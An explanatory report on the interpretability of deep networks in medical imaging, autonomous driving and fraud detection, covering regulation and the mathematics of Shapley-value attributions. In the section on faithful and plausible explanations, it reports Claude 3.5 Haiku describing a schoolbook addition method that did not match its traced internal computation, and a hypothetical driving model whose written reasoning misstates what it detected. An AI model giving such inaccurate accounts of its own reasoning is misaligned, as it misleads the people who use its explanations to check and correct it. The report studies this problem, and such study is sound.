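# Can deep neural networks be made interpretable enough for medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and fraud detection?

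## Deep networks, the three decisions, and what an explanation is for

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a row of numbers, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and a training procedure, but they do not write the rules the network follows. The procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the known answers for a large set of examples. Hospitals use such networks to look for disease in scans, car makers to choose a path through traffic, and banks to score payments for fraud. Interpretability, which many researchers call explainability, is the attempt to give people a usable account of why a network produced a particular output or how it behaves in general.

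### How a network computes, and why its weights are not reasons

The basic part of a network is a unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. In a very common design it passes the total on if the total is positive, and passes on zero otherwise:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A layer is a set of units that work on the same inputs. The next layer takes their outputs as its inputs, and the last layer produces a score.

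Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks small enough to analyze part by part. Each network takes eight numbers describing a request for a radiotherapy plan and produces a score. If the score is positive, the request goes to a physicist instead of to automated planning. Each network has two inner layers of 16 units, with 433 weights and biases in total. One rule it must learn is that no plan can work if the doctor's dose limit for the spinal cord is below the lowest dose achievable in that patient's anatomy.

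A single unit could implement that rule. With a weight of +1 on the achievable dose, −1 on the limit, and a bias of zero, it switches on exactly when the achievable dose exceeds the limit. The network receives doses in units of 10 gray (the gray is the unit of radiation dose), so if the bias is changed to −0.3, the unit stays off until the gap exceeds 3 gray. It then fails to catch a request whose achievable dose is 2 gray over the limit. Nusrat and Nusrat deliberately trained an error of this size into some of their networks.

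So a weight can have a meaning, and in a network this small a patient person may find it. This is harder in larger networks, and an image network in a hospital may well have millions of weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, so there is no one meaning per unit to find. The method a network has learned may also look nothing like a person's. One small network learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock face. It used Fourier transforms, which split signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

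Since November 2026, researchers have tested more directly how much a network's weights reveal by giving all of them to a large language model and asking what the network does. In Nusrat and Nusrat's study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but it cleared only two of five healthy ones unprompted, and running the networks against the written protocol caught every flaw. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a network that plays Whac-A-Mole. Astra located the nine holes, but it wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it and failed to identify the action that whacks.

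*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a stranger failure. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 all of the roughly 125,000 weights of a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Opus misidentified it as a classifier of animal photos and labelled one output "frog", although that output is favoured by a feature that fires most on trees. The weights determine how the network combines inputs into outputs, but they don't record what those inputs and outputs represent in the world the training data came from.

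Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) seriously qualifies these results. When Astra was allowed to write and run its own analysis programs, it solved all 448 problems whose answers the weights alone determine. But 241 of its 243 failures involved networks that had learned their weights from data, as every diagnostic, driving and fraud network does. A newer version of Astra did much better on a set of the hardest tasks, so this limit is not fixed.

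Access to the weights may matter less than it seems. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, had language models audit networks that predict death after a brain haemorrhage in simulated patients. Without tools, the language models' readings of the raw weights became unreliable at 3,457 weights. With a tool for running calculations, a language model that could only query the network for predictions did as well as one that also had the weights, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. On this evidence, a hospital does not yet gain much by obtaining the weights from its vendor.

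### Three decisions

In January 2025, a public clinic in Singapore began running every chest X-ray through a commercial network, Lunit INSIGHT CXR. The network was trained on 262,445 adult X-rays, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, and looks for ten findings, including fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. It scores each finding from 0 to 100 and marks its location with a coloured overlay called a heat map.

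*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinics act on the network's rating. If the network rates an image normal, the doctor can look at it and send the patient home without waiting for a radiologist. A radiologist still reports on it by the following day, and the clinic can call the patient back. An image rated abnormal goes to a radiologist the same day, though a confident doctor may act sooner. The doctor can therefore overrule the network within minutes, and the radiologist can do so within about a day.

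The clinic had set the alarm threshold low so that the network would miss few abnormal images. At that setting, the network caught 93.2% of abnormal images in a local test and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the normal ones. Over about ten weeks, it flagged 410 of 587 images as abnormal. Doctors found the heat map useful when it marked a single spot, but one said "I'm scratching my head" about cases where it lit up all over.

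People who want to learn from a diagnostic network's mistakes find out about missed cases last. The radiologist's report is a second opinion, and confirming the diagnosis can take far longer. Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues (2021), in *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*, followed 2,129 patients in Leeds who had a chest X-ray in the year before a lung cancer diagnosis. People, not networks, had read these X-rays. The median wait until diagnosis was 43 days when the first X-ray raised a concern that called for follow-up, and 204 days when it did not. The real median for missed cancers is probably longer, because the study left out anyone diagnosed more than a year after the X-ray.

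A network driving a car has to act before anyone can read an explanation of its decision. At 108 kilometres an hour the car covers 30 metres every second, so if the network recomputes its path ten times a second, the car travels three metres between plans. A supervising driver can brake or take the wheel if they are watching. In a driverless car, a passenger can at most ask it to stop, and a remote helper can advise a stranded vehicle but can do little to prevent a collision one second away. If the path was bad enough, a crash shows it immediately. If nothing happens, it is often hard to tell whether the path was good or another road user made room.

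Card payments are faster still. When a customer taps a card, the shop sends a request to the bank that issued the card, and a neural network scores the payment within milliseconds based on the amount, the type of shop, the device, the account's recent history and similar data. The bank approves the payment if the score is low and blocks it if the score is high. For scores in between, the bank may ask for a second proof of identity or put the case in an analyst's queue. The analyst has minutes to review it, though the money may already have moved. The customer can also intervene by ringing the bank.

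A bank usually learns of fraud it missed when the cardholder reads a statement and disputes the charge, which may take weeks. A blocked payment never goes through, so the bank may not find out that it was legitimate unless the customer complains. The bank therefore has better records of the fraud it missed than of the legitimate payments it blocked, and it trains its next network on those records.

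### What people want an explanation for

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argued that what counts as interpretable depends on a person's role in relation to the system. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) sorted needs by what the person is trying to do, such as debugging a model. Five such purposes matter in the three fields.

Most people think of an explanation as a way to check a single decision. The doctor in Singapore looks at the heat map, then at the lung, and decides whether to believe the score. This check takes time, and a fraud analyst has some but a driver in traffic does not.

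Developers want to find faults before release, so they care about patterns across thousands of cases. They typically hope to catch shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but are not sound reasons for it. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) mention networks that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. Such a network can score well in testing and then miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has not yet been treated.

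An investigator starts work after the harm has occurred and may have months to find the cause. An explanation that describes the wrong cause is worse than none, because it leads people to fix the wrong thing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the car's written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the written reasoning would look for a detection failure, although the system had detected the cyclist and misclassified it.

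Then there is the person on the receiving end, who may want to contest the decision. A customer with a blocked card wants to know which fact to correct or what to do differently, and has little use for a tour of the network. (What the law entitles that customer to is a separate matter.)

The fifth purpose is to set trust at the right level, so that people follow the model when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Researchers call following it when it is wrong overreliance. An explanation might help prevent this, but so might an error rate. A briefing on the tool's sensitivity reassured one of the Singapore doctors, though it did not explain any individual decision.

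Whether a network is "interpretable enough" therefore depends on who needs the explanation and for what purpose. For a doctor who wants to know where to look again, the Singapore heat map is enough if it usually marks the right spot. A developer who wants to rule out a shortcut needs much more, because when the map highlights a collapsed lung, the network may be detecting the chest drain in the same place. The patient, who cannot read an X-ray, learns almost nothing from the map.

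### Kinds of explanation

Engineers compute a post hoc explanation after a model has produced its output, because the model was not built to be readable. The alternative is a readable model, whose steps a person can follow without a separate explanation. Durak and colleagues note that post hoc methods dominate in radiology because many of the tools in use are complex networks that offer no other kind of explanation.

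Research falls into four families:

- Feature attributions give each input (a pixel, a lab value, a payment field) a number for its contribution to one output. A heat map is an attribution drawn over an image, and a Shapley value is one that averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be revealed.
- Readable models replace the opaque network with something a person can follow, such as a short decision tree.
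- Work on internal features looks inside the network for patterns of activity that people can name, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activity into many features of which only a few are active at once.
- Written reasoning is the step-by-step text that a model produces with its answer. Vision-language-action models, which drive from camera images, produce such text together with a planned path.

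### Faithful and plausible

All four families face the same difficulty, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the terms later work still uses for it. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be far from what it computed. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older language model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined features that do calculation with something like a remembered table entry for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right, and the schoolbook method would also produce it, so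 a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation. But anyone who used that explanation to predict the model's mistakes would wrongly look for errors in carrying.

An explanation can also look wrong and be accurate. A heat map that highlights a chest drain looks absurd to a radiologist, but it may accurately show what the network responds to, which would make it very useful to a developer.

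The difference does not show in the explanation itself, so asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that better decisions by users do not prove it. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions than they would without the system, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

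This affects how to read nearly all the evidence in the field. An experiment in which doctors improve with explanations shows that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful. Showing faithfulness requires an intervention test, in which researchers change an input, an internal feature or a reasoning step and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. It must also be possible for the explanation to fail the test, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) insists.

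According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), how faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter would work for setting trust but would be disastrous for a crash investigation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because any explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong about it somewhere. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. They also think the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be tested like any other.

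Researchers have been slow to do this testing. Durak and colleagues cite a count of radiology studies published between 2016 and January 2021. Of the 179 studies of deep networks that included some form of explanation, only one used a formal measure of how good the explanation was.

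## What laws, regulators and users ask to have explained

The best-known legal right to an explanation of an AI decision, Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, does not apply when a network misreads an X-ray, a driverless car swerves or a bank blocks a card. Other laws do cover these cases, but most require companies to disclose material such as instructions, test evidence or crash data rather than the network's reasons.

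### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The second generally covers AI in products that need outside certification under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, including the one on medical devices.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission, *Article 13*, official online edition including the 2026 amendments). Makers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but these have to describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A maker whose network offers no explanations could plausibly comply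 by publishing good error rates and telling doctors what a score of 70 means.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Neither article sets a test for whether an explanation faithfully represents the system. If a heat map convinced doctors but misrepresented the network, a regulator could argue that nobody can "correctly interpret" an output with it, but would have to base that argument on very general wording.

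If an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 lets that person ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations". According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, these must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The hospital, employer or agency therefore has to explain its decision, but Article 86 does not require the developer to explain the network. The right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, except safety components in road traffic and other critical infrastructure.

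The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules less than a month before the first of them were due to apply. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, which include medical devices.

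Article 86 is in a different chapter, which lawmakers did not postpone, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, mostly does not apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts operators of systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless someone significantly changes the system's design afterwards (official text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). Public authorities have no such permanent exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, these provisions leave a person with little to enforce under Article 86 for some time, though no court has settled the point.

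### Medicine: explaining as a way out of regulation

A network that reads chest X-rays is a medical device in the EU, so the doctor using it will not benefit from Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act before August 2028. If a private hospital installs one in 2027 and nobody redesigns it, the articles may never apply to it. The duties could also shrink, because the Commission has a new power to lift requirements that device law already covers, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

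Article 86 gives patients no right to an explanation of a diagnosis, even when a network wrongly clears them of lung cancer, because diagnosis is not an Annex III use. Annex III does cover sorting patients in an emergency department. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes among its examples of high-risk uses software that ranks emergency patients by priority without diagnosing them. A patient whom such software moves down the queue could therefore claim an explanation.

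In the United States, a software maker can use explanation to stay out of regulation altogether. Congress decided in 2016 that some decision-support software is not a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the conditions. Its current interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version only three weeks old. Software escapes device regulation if it meets all four of these conditions:

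- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal such as a heart trace, or a pattern of such signals.
- It works with medical information of the kind doctors discuss, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct the professional's judgment.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

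The first condition excludes every network that reads scans. Such a network remains a device however well its output can be explained, and its maker has to satisfy the FDA on safety and effectiveness. The condition about explanation is therefore irrelevant to most deep networks in radiology, but it matters for software that works from the patient's record.

For that software, the FDA sets out what a professional needs to review the basis for its recommendations. The maker should describe in plain language how it developed the algorithm, what data it used and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. One FDA example is a program that suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease, based on their age and how many steps they walk a day. It shows the patient's averages next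 to those of similar patients and warns the doctor if many days of data are missing.

A good doctor could check that program's advice without knowing its inner workings. The FDA adds that it helps to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. That is simple to show if the software matches patients to a written guideline, but it is much less clear what would count as showing a deep network's logic. The FDA expects an adequate account of the basis for the software's advice "regardless of the complexity of the software", but it does not ask for a faithfulness test, and a maker might satisfy it with good documentation and a sensible display of the inputs.

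The exemption also excludes software that supports critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the FDA does not accept that a professional can review the basis of the advice in those cases. It gives automation bias as a reason. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking history and a few other facts. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA will oversee. Denying the exemption when nobody has time to read the explanation seems right.

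According to *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a comparison with the 2022 version by the consultancy Hardian Health, the FDA also now more explicitly permits software that offers a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate. A doctor who sees one option has less to compare it with, and so has to rely more on the explanation to judge it.

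### What doctors say they want

When surveyed, doctors say they want explanations. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that an AI system should explain its diagnosis. Nearly two thirds agreed strongly. Wagner and Schlippe call the participants physicians, but 15% were medical students. Most participants said they had no experience with AI-based diagnosis, so their answers mostly describe what they expected to need.

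The participants rated eight ways of explaining a chest X-ray diagnosis, as well as no explanation at all, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their favourite was a box drawn around the suspicious area together with a written report, which scored 4.18 for being understandable. Heat maps scored 2.73, below the 3.24 for a diagnosis with no explanation, and participants also thought heat maps would slow them down. The Singapore clinic's network, a commercial product, produces heat maps, so it doesn't match the participants' stated preference.

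A box and a written report closely resemble what a radiologist would hand over, and Wagner and Schlippe suggest that this familiarity may explain why the report scored well. That is a reason for caution, because the ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

Wagner and Schlippe also showed each participant one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each method. Across all the methods, half trusted the false diagnoses. With the popular box and report, 32% of participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. So the people who asked for explanations were often wrong when they had them. (Whether the explanations themselves helped or hurt is a question for controlled experiments.)

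The survey is small, but studies of this kind averaged only 8.3 participants in an earlier review that Wagner and Schlippe cite. The 88% is good evidence that doctors would welcome explanations, but it is a poor guide to which ones a hospital should buy, because preferring an explanation did not protect participants from false advice.

### Driving: safety cases and recorded data

Regulators of driverless cars want evidence about the whole system. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation 185. It is for countries that approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold, such as EU members and Japan. A parallel text is for countries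 that don't require this approval, such as the United States. Those countries must still put the parallel text through their own rule-making, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

The main document a manufacturer must produce is a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life and, according to UN News (2026), have it audited. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report problems.

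According to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The January draft set the standard at the level of "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

None of these duties requires a manufacturer to explain a manoeuvre. Under these duties alone, a manufacturer could win approval for a network whose individual decisions nobody can explain, provided the evidence shows that it drives safely. The manufacturer might still choose to use explanation methods to find faults or strengthen the safety case.

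The new framework also sets uniform rules for data recording, as it does for safety and approval (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). A recording might show that the car began to brake half a second before the impact, but investigators would have to test the network to learn why it did not brake sooner.

Manufacturers must give users of automated driving systems clear guidance on how the system works, its limits and the precautions to take, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs. This guidance describes the system in general and doesn't explain individual decisions, such as why the car stopped in the middle of a junction.

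Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach. Ministers can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. They must also write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. These inspectors would have more use for a faithful explanation than anyone else in the British scheme, but the Act does not require manufacturers to build networks that can provide one. In 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for bringing the Act fully into effect.

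The United States has relied on crash reporting. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The version of the order in effect since June 2025 gives them five days to report the most serious crashes. A report includes the speed before the crash, the road conditions, whether the system was on shortly before impact and a short narrative. The company does not have to explain why the software took the path it did, although the agency can demand more information if it opens a defect investigation.

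### Fraud: a right to reasons, with large holes

The AI Act exempts financial fraud detection from its high-risk rules. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists systems that judge a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". According to Mondaq's *High-risk AI in financial services*, the Commission's draft guidelines apply this exception to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection, and treat anti-money-laundering systems similarly. Articles 13, 14 and 86 therefore do not apply to the typical network that scores card payments.

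Governments that look for benefit fraud get no such exemption. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that scans sickness benefit applications for signs of fraud and passes suspicious ones to a human case handler. The Commission reasons that a flag can delay or stop a payment even though a person makes the final decision. A flag that sends a bank transfer to an analyst can do the same, but the bank's customer has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

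A bank customer can rely on the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but the person can then contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

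Lawyers argued for years about whether those words amounted to a right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions, an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, read them broadly. He or she took them to cover both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result.

The Court ruled on the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far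 different personal data would have led to a different result.

The words "actually applied" in this ruling come closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in the AI Act, since a company could not comply by giving a plausible account of some other procedure. A company can also test the suggested explanation by changing an input and running the model again. A bank could do this even with a network that nobody can interpret, and might find, for example, that it would have approved a payment made from the customer's usual phone.

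But the case was about credit, and the law less clearly covers a blocked payment. Article 22 applies only when a computer decides alone, so it does not apply if an analyst makes a real decision. If the network blocks the payment by itself, the bank can argue that one failed purchase is not a serious enough effect, though freezing an account that holds someone's wages probably is. Under the Court's ruling, a company that wants to protect its method as a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

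Payment law gives customers a faster but less detailed explanation. Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank that blocks a card must notify the customer and give the reason, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless doing so would compromise security or break another law. A bank can probably comply by saying "suspected fraud", without explaining what the customer could correct. American credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for turning down a loan, but generally not for declining a card at the till.

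In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, calls for explanations that let people challenge AI decisions effectively. In fraud detection, an explanation detailed enough to help an honest customer do this also helps thieves avoid detection. Someone using a stolen card who learns that they were caught because they used a new phone will try to get around that check.

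Suspected money laundering is an even harder case, because the bank may have a good explanation that it cannot legally share. In the United States, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities is not allowed to tell the people involved about the report. In Britain, telling a suspect about such a report can be a crime under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. Card fraud is usually different, because the cardholder is probably the victim and the bank has good reason to contact them.

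The demand for explanation inside banks is older than deep learning. In guidance from 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have people independent of the developers challenge each model, and to document it, including its assumptions and limits, clearly enough for someone unfamiliar with it to follow. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, in principles that took effect in May 2024, expects banks to consider how interpretable a model is when they decide how closely to scrutinise it. The readers of these documents are specialists who have weeks to spend and want to know how the model behaves across many payments, whereas a customer at a till wants to know about a single payment.

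### Who can ask for what, and when

| Field | Person | What they can get | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Doctor in the EU | Output they can interpret, known limits and the power to override | From 2 August 2028, mainly for new or redesigned devices |
| Medicine | US doctor using software that reads no images or signals | The basis of each recommendation | Now, if the maker wants to avoid device regulation |
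| Medicine | Patient in the EU | No explanation of a diagnosis under Article 86 | Not applicable |
| Driving | User of a driverless car | Guidance on how the system works and its limits | As countries put the June 2026 UN rules into effect |
| Driving | Safety authority | A safety case and reports on cars in service; crash reports in the US | Before approval and afterwards; within five days of a serious US crash |
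| Fraud | Bank customer in the EU | The reason for a blocked card, unless security or another law prevents it | Before the block or immediately afterwards |
| Fraud | Bank customer in the EU, after a serious and fully automated decision | The procedure and principles the bank applied to their data | Normally within a month of asking |
| Fraud | Benefit claimant whom an EU authority's system flags | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On paper since 2 August 2026, in practice probably later |
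| Fraud | Person whom a bank reports for suspected money laundering | Nothing about the report from the bank | Not applicable |

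## What mathematics proves about feature attributions

A bank that wants to tell a customer which facts made a payment look suspicious will probably use a feature attribution, which assigns a number to each field of the payment. Researchers have proved mathematically that these numbers depend heavily on choices the customer never sees, and that the most popular attributions can be useless for answering some questions about a network.

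### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a game among players who had earned them together. To explain a network, researchers treat the input fields as the players and the output as the winnings. The Shapley value of field i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of fields, and S is a set of fields that does not include i. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. The term v(S) is the network's average output when only the fields in S are available, so the second bracket is the change in that average from adding field i to S.

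The first bracket is a weight. |S| is the number of fields in S, and the exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller positive whole number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The weight is the probability that exactly the fields in S come before i when all the fields are put in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that field i makes when the fields are added in random order, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

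Shapley proved that no other formula meets four conditions:

- The values add up to the difference between this output and the average output, a property called completeness.
- Two fields that always make the same difference get the same value.
- A field that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If one game is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs, a property called linearity.

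This proof, which people often cite as a reason to trust Shapley values, takes v as given. It doesn't show how to work out what a network would do with half its inputs missing, and that omission matters a lot.

The formula also takes a lot of computation when there are many fields. Each field is either in or out of a subset, so d fields have 2^d subsets. The radiotherapy network that Nusrat and Nusrat studied has eight inputs and therefore 256 subsets, which a computer can go through almost instantly. Twenty fields have about a million subsets, and 50 have more than a quadrillion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 fields.

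Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show that software can quickly compute two common versions of Shapley values for decision trees and for collections of trees that output a number. They also prove that for several kinds of neural network, even the simplest version, where a single reference case supplies all the missing values, is hard to compute. "Hard" means that computer scientists don't expect any method to be fast in every case.

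So most software estimates the Shapley values. KernelSHAP, a widely used method, runs the network on a sample of the subsets and fits a formula that adds up one number per field. If it used all the subsets, the fit would give the exact values. With a sample, it gives an estimate with no guarantee of accuracy.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) provides the guarantee. Its program calculates the least and the most that a field could add across a group of subsets, then splits the group and repeats the calculation, so the two limits close in on the true value. The program can handle far more subsets than earlier exact methods, but its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of fields.

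Fraud scoring leaves no time for this. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, trained a separate model to produce the Shapley values in a single pass, which is fast enough for systems that must respond in milliseconds. An analyst who sees those values in a bar chart is looking at one model's prediction about another. (Whether the chart helps the analyst is a matter for experiments.)

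### Half the credit for a field the network ignores

Suppose a network scores a card payment at 0.8 if the card is foreign and 0.2 if it is domestic. Half of all payments use foreign cards, so the average score is 0.5. The bank also records whether the shipping address is foreign. In its data the address always matches the card, but the network ignores the address. A payment with a foreign card scores 0.8, which is 0.3 above average. How much of that 0.3 should an attribution method assign to the card, and how much to the address?

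A network cannot run with a field missing, so the software has to fill the gap with something. With independent filling, it draws the missing field from all the bank's payments, whatever the known fields are. With conditional filling, it draws only from payments that match the known fields. These are the average scores v(S) for the foreign payment:

| Fields known | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
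|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Card only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Address only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Card and address | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two columns differ only when the address alone is known. With independent filling, the card is foreign half the time, so the average stays at 0.5. Conditional filling uses only payments with a foreign address, and all of those have foreign cards.

The two fields can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. If the card comes first, it adds 0.3 and the address adds nothing, whichever way the software fills in the missing field. If the address comes first, the result depends on the filling method. Under independent filling, the address adds nothing and the card then adds 0.3, so on average the card gets 0.3 and the address gets 0. Under conditional filling, the address adds 0.3 and the card then adds nothing, so each field gets 0.15 on average. The address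 therefore gets half the credit even though the network never uses it.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) used an example with the same structure to argue that conditional filling is the wrong way to explain a model. Janzing and colleagues reasoned that, however cards and addresses are related in the world, only the inputs cause the output inside the computer. To find the effect of one input, they would therefore set it and leave the others as they would have been anyway, which is what independent filling does. The inventors of SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, had proposed conditional filling as the ideal and used independent filling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was already correct and warned other researchers against trying to improve it.

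In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that no single version is right in general. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. For each borrower, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set each feature to its average in that order and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling. This makes sense because changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change the prediction.

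They then turned to a problem where the goal is to find the true causes rather than to explain the model. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, and trained a model to predict it. Conditional filling was better at finding the 40. The model had relied on a few genes from groups that vary together, and conditional filling spread the credit across each group, which might include the true causes.

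Independent filling shows what this network responds to, while conditional filling shows which facts go together with a high score. The blocked customer needs the independent values. If the bank gave them the conditional values, they might change the shipping address because of its 0.15, and their next payment would get the same score.

However, independent filling can create inputs that never occur in real data. In the example, it makes the software score payments with a foreign card and a domestic address, a combination that never occurs in the bank's data. In medicine, it could easily produce a record of a pregnant man. The unrealistic payments are harmless in the example because the network ignores the address. But a real network may behave erratically on combinations absent from its training data, and the attribution would then partly reflect its behaviour on payments that nobody makes.

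Conditional filling avoids most such cases, but it is harder to compute. Marzouk and colleagues list it as intractable even for decision trees when the averages come from an ordinary dataset. Auditors might also use it to look for models that depend on a forbidden fact through its substitutes. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it the patients' body mass index, and conditional filling still assigned the index some importance because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist size.

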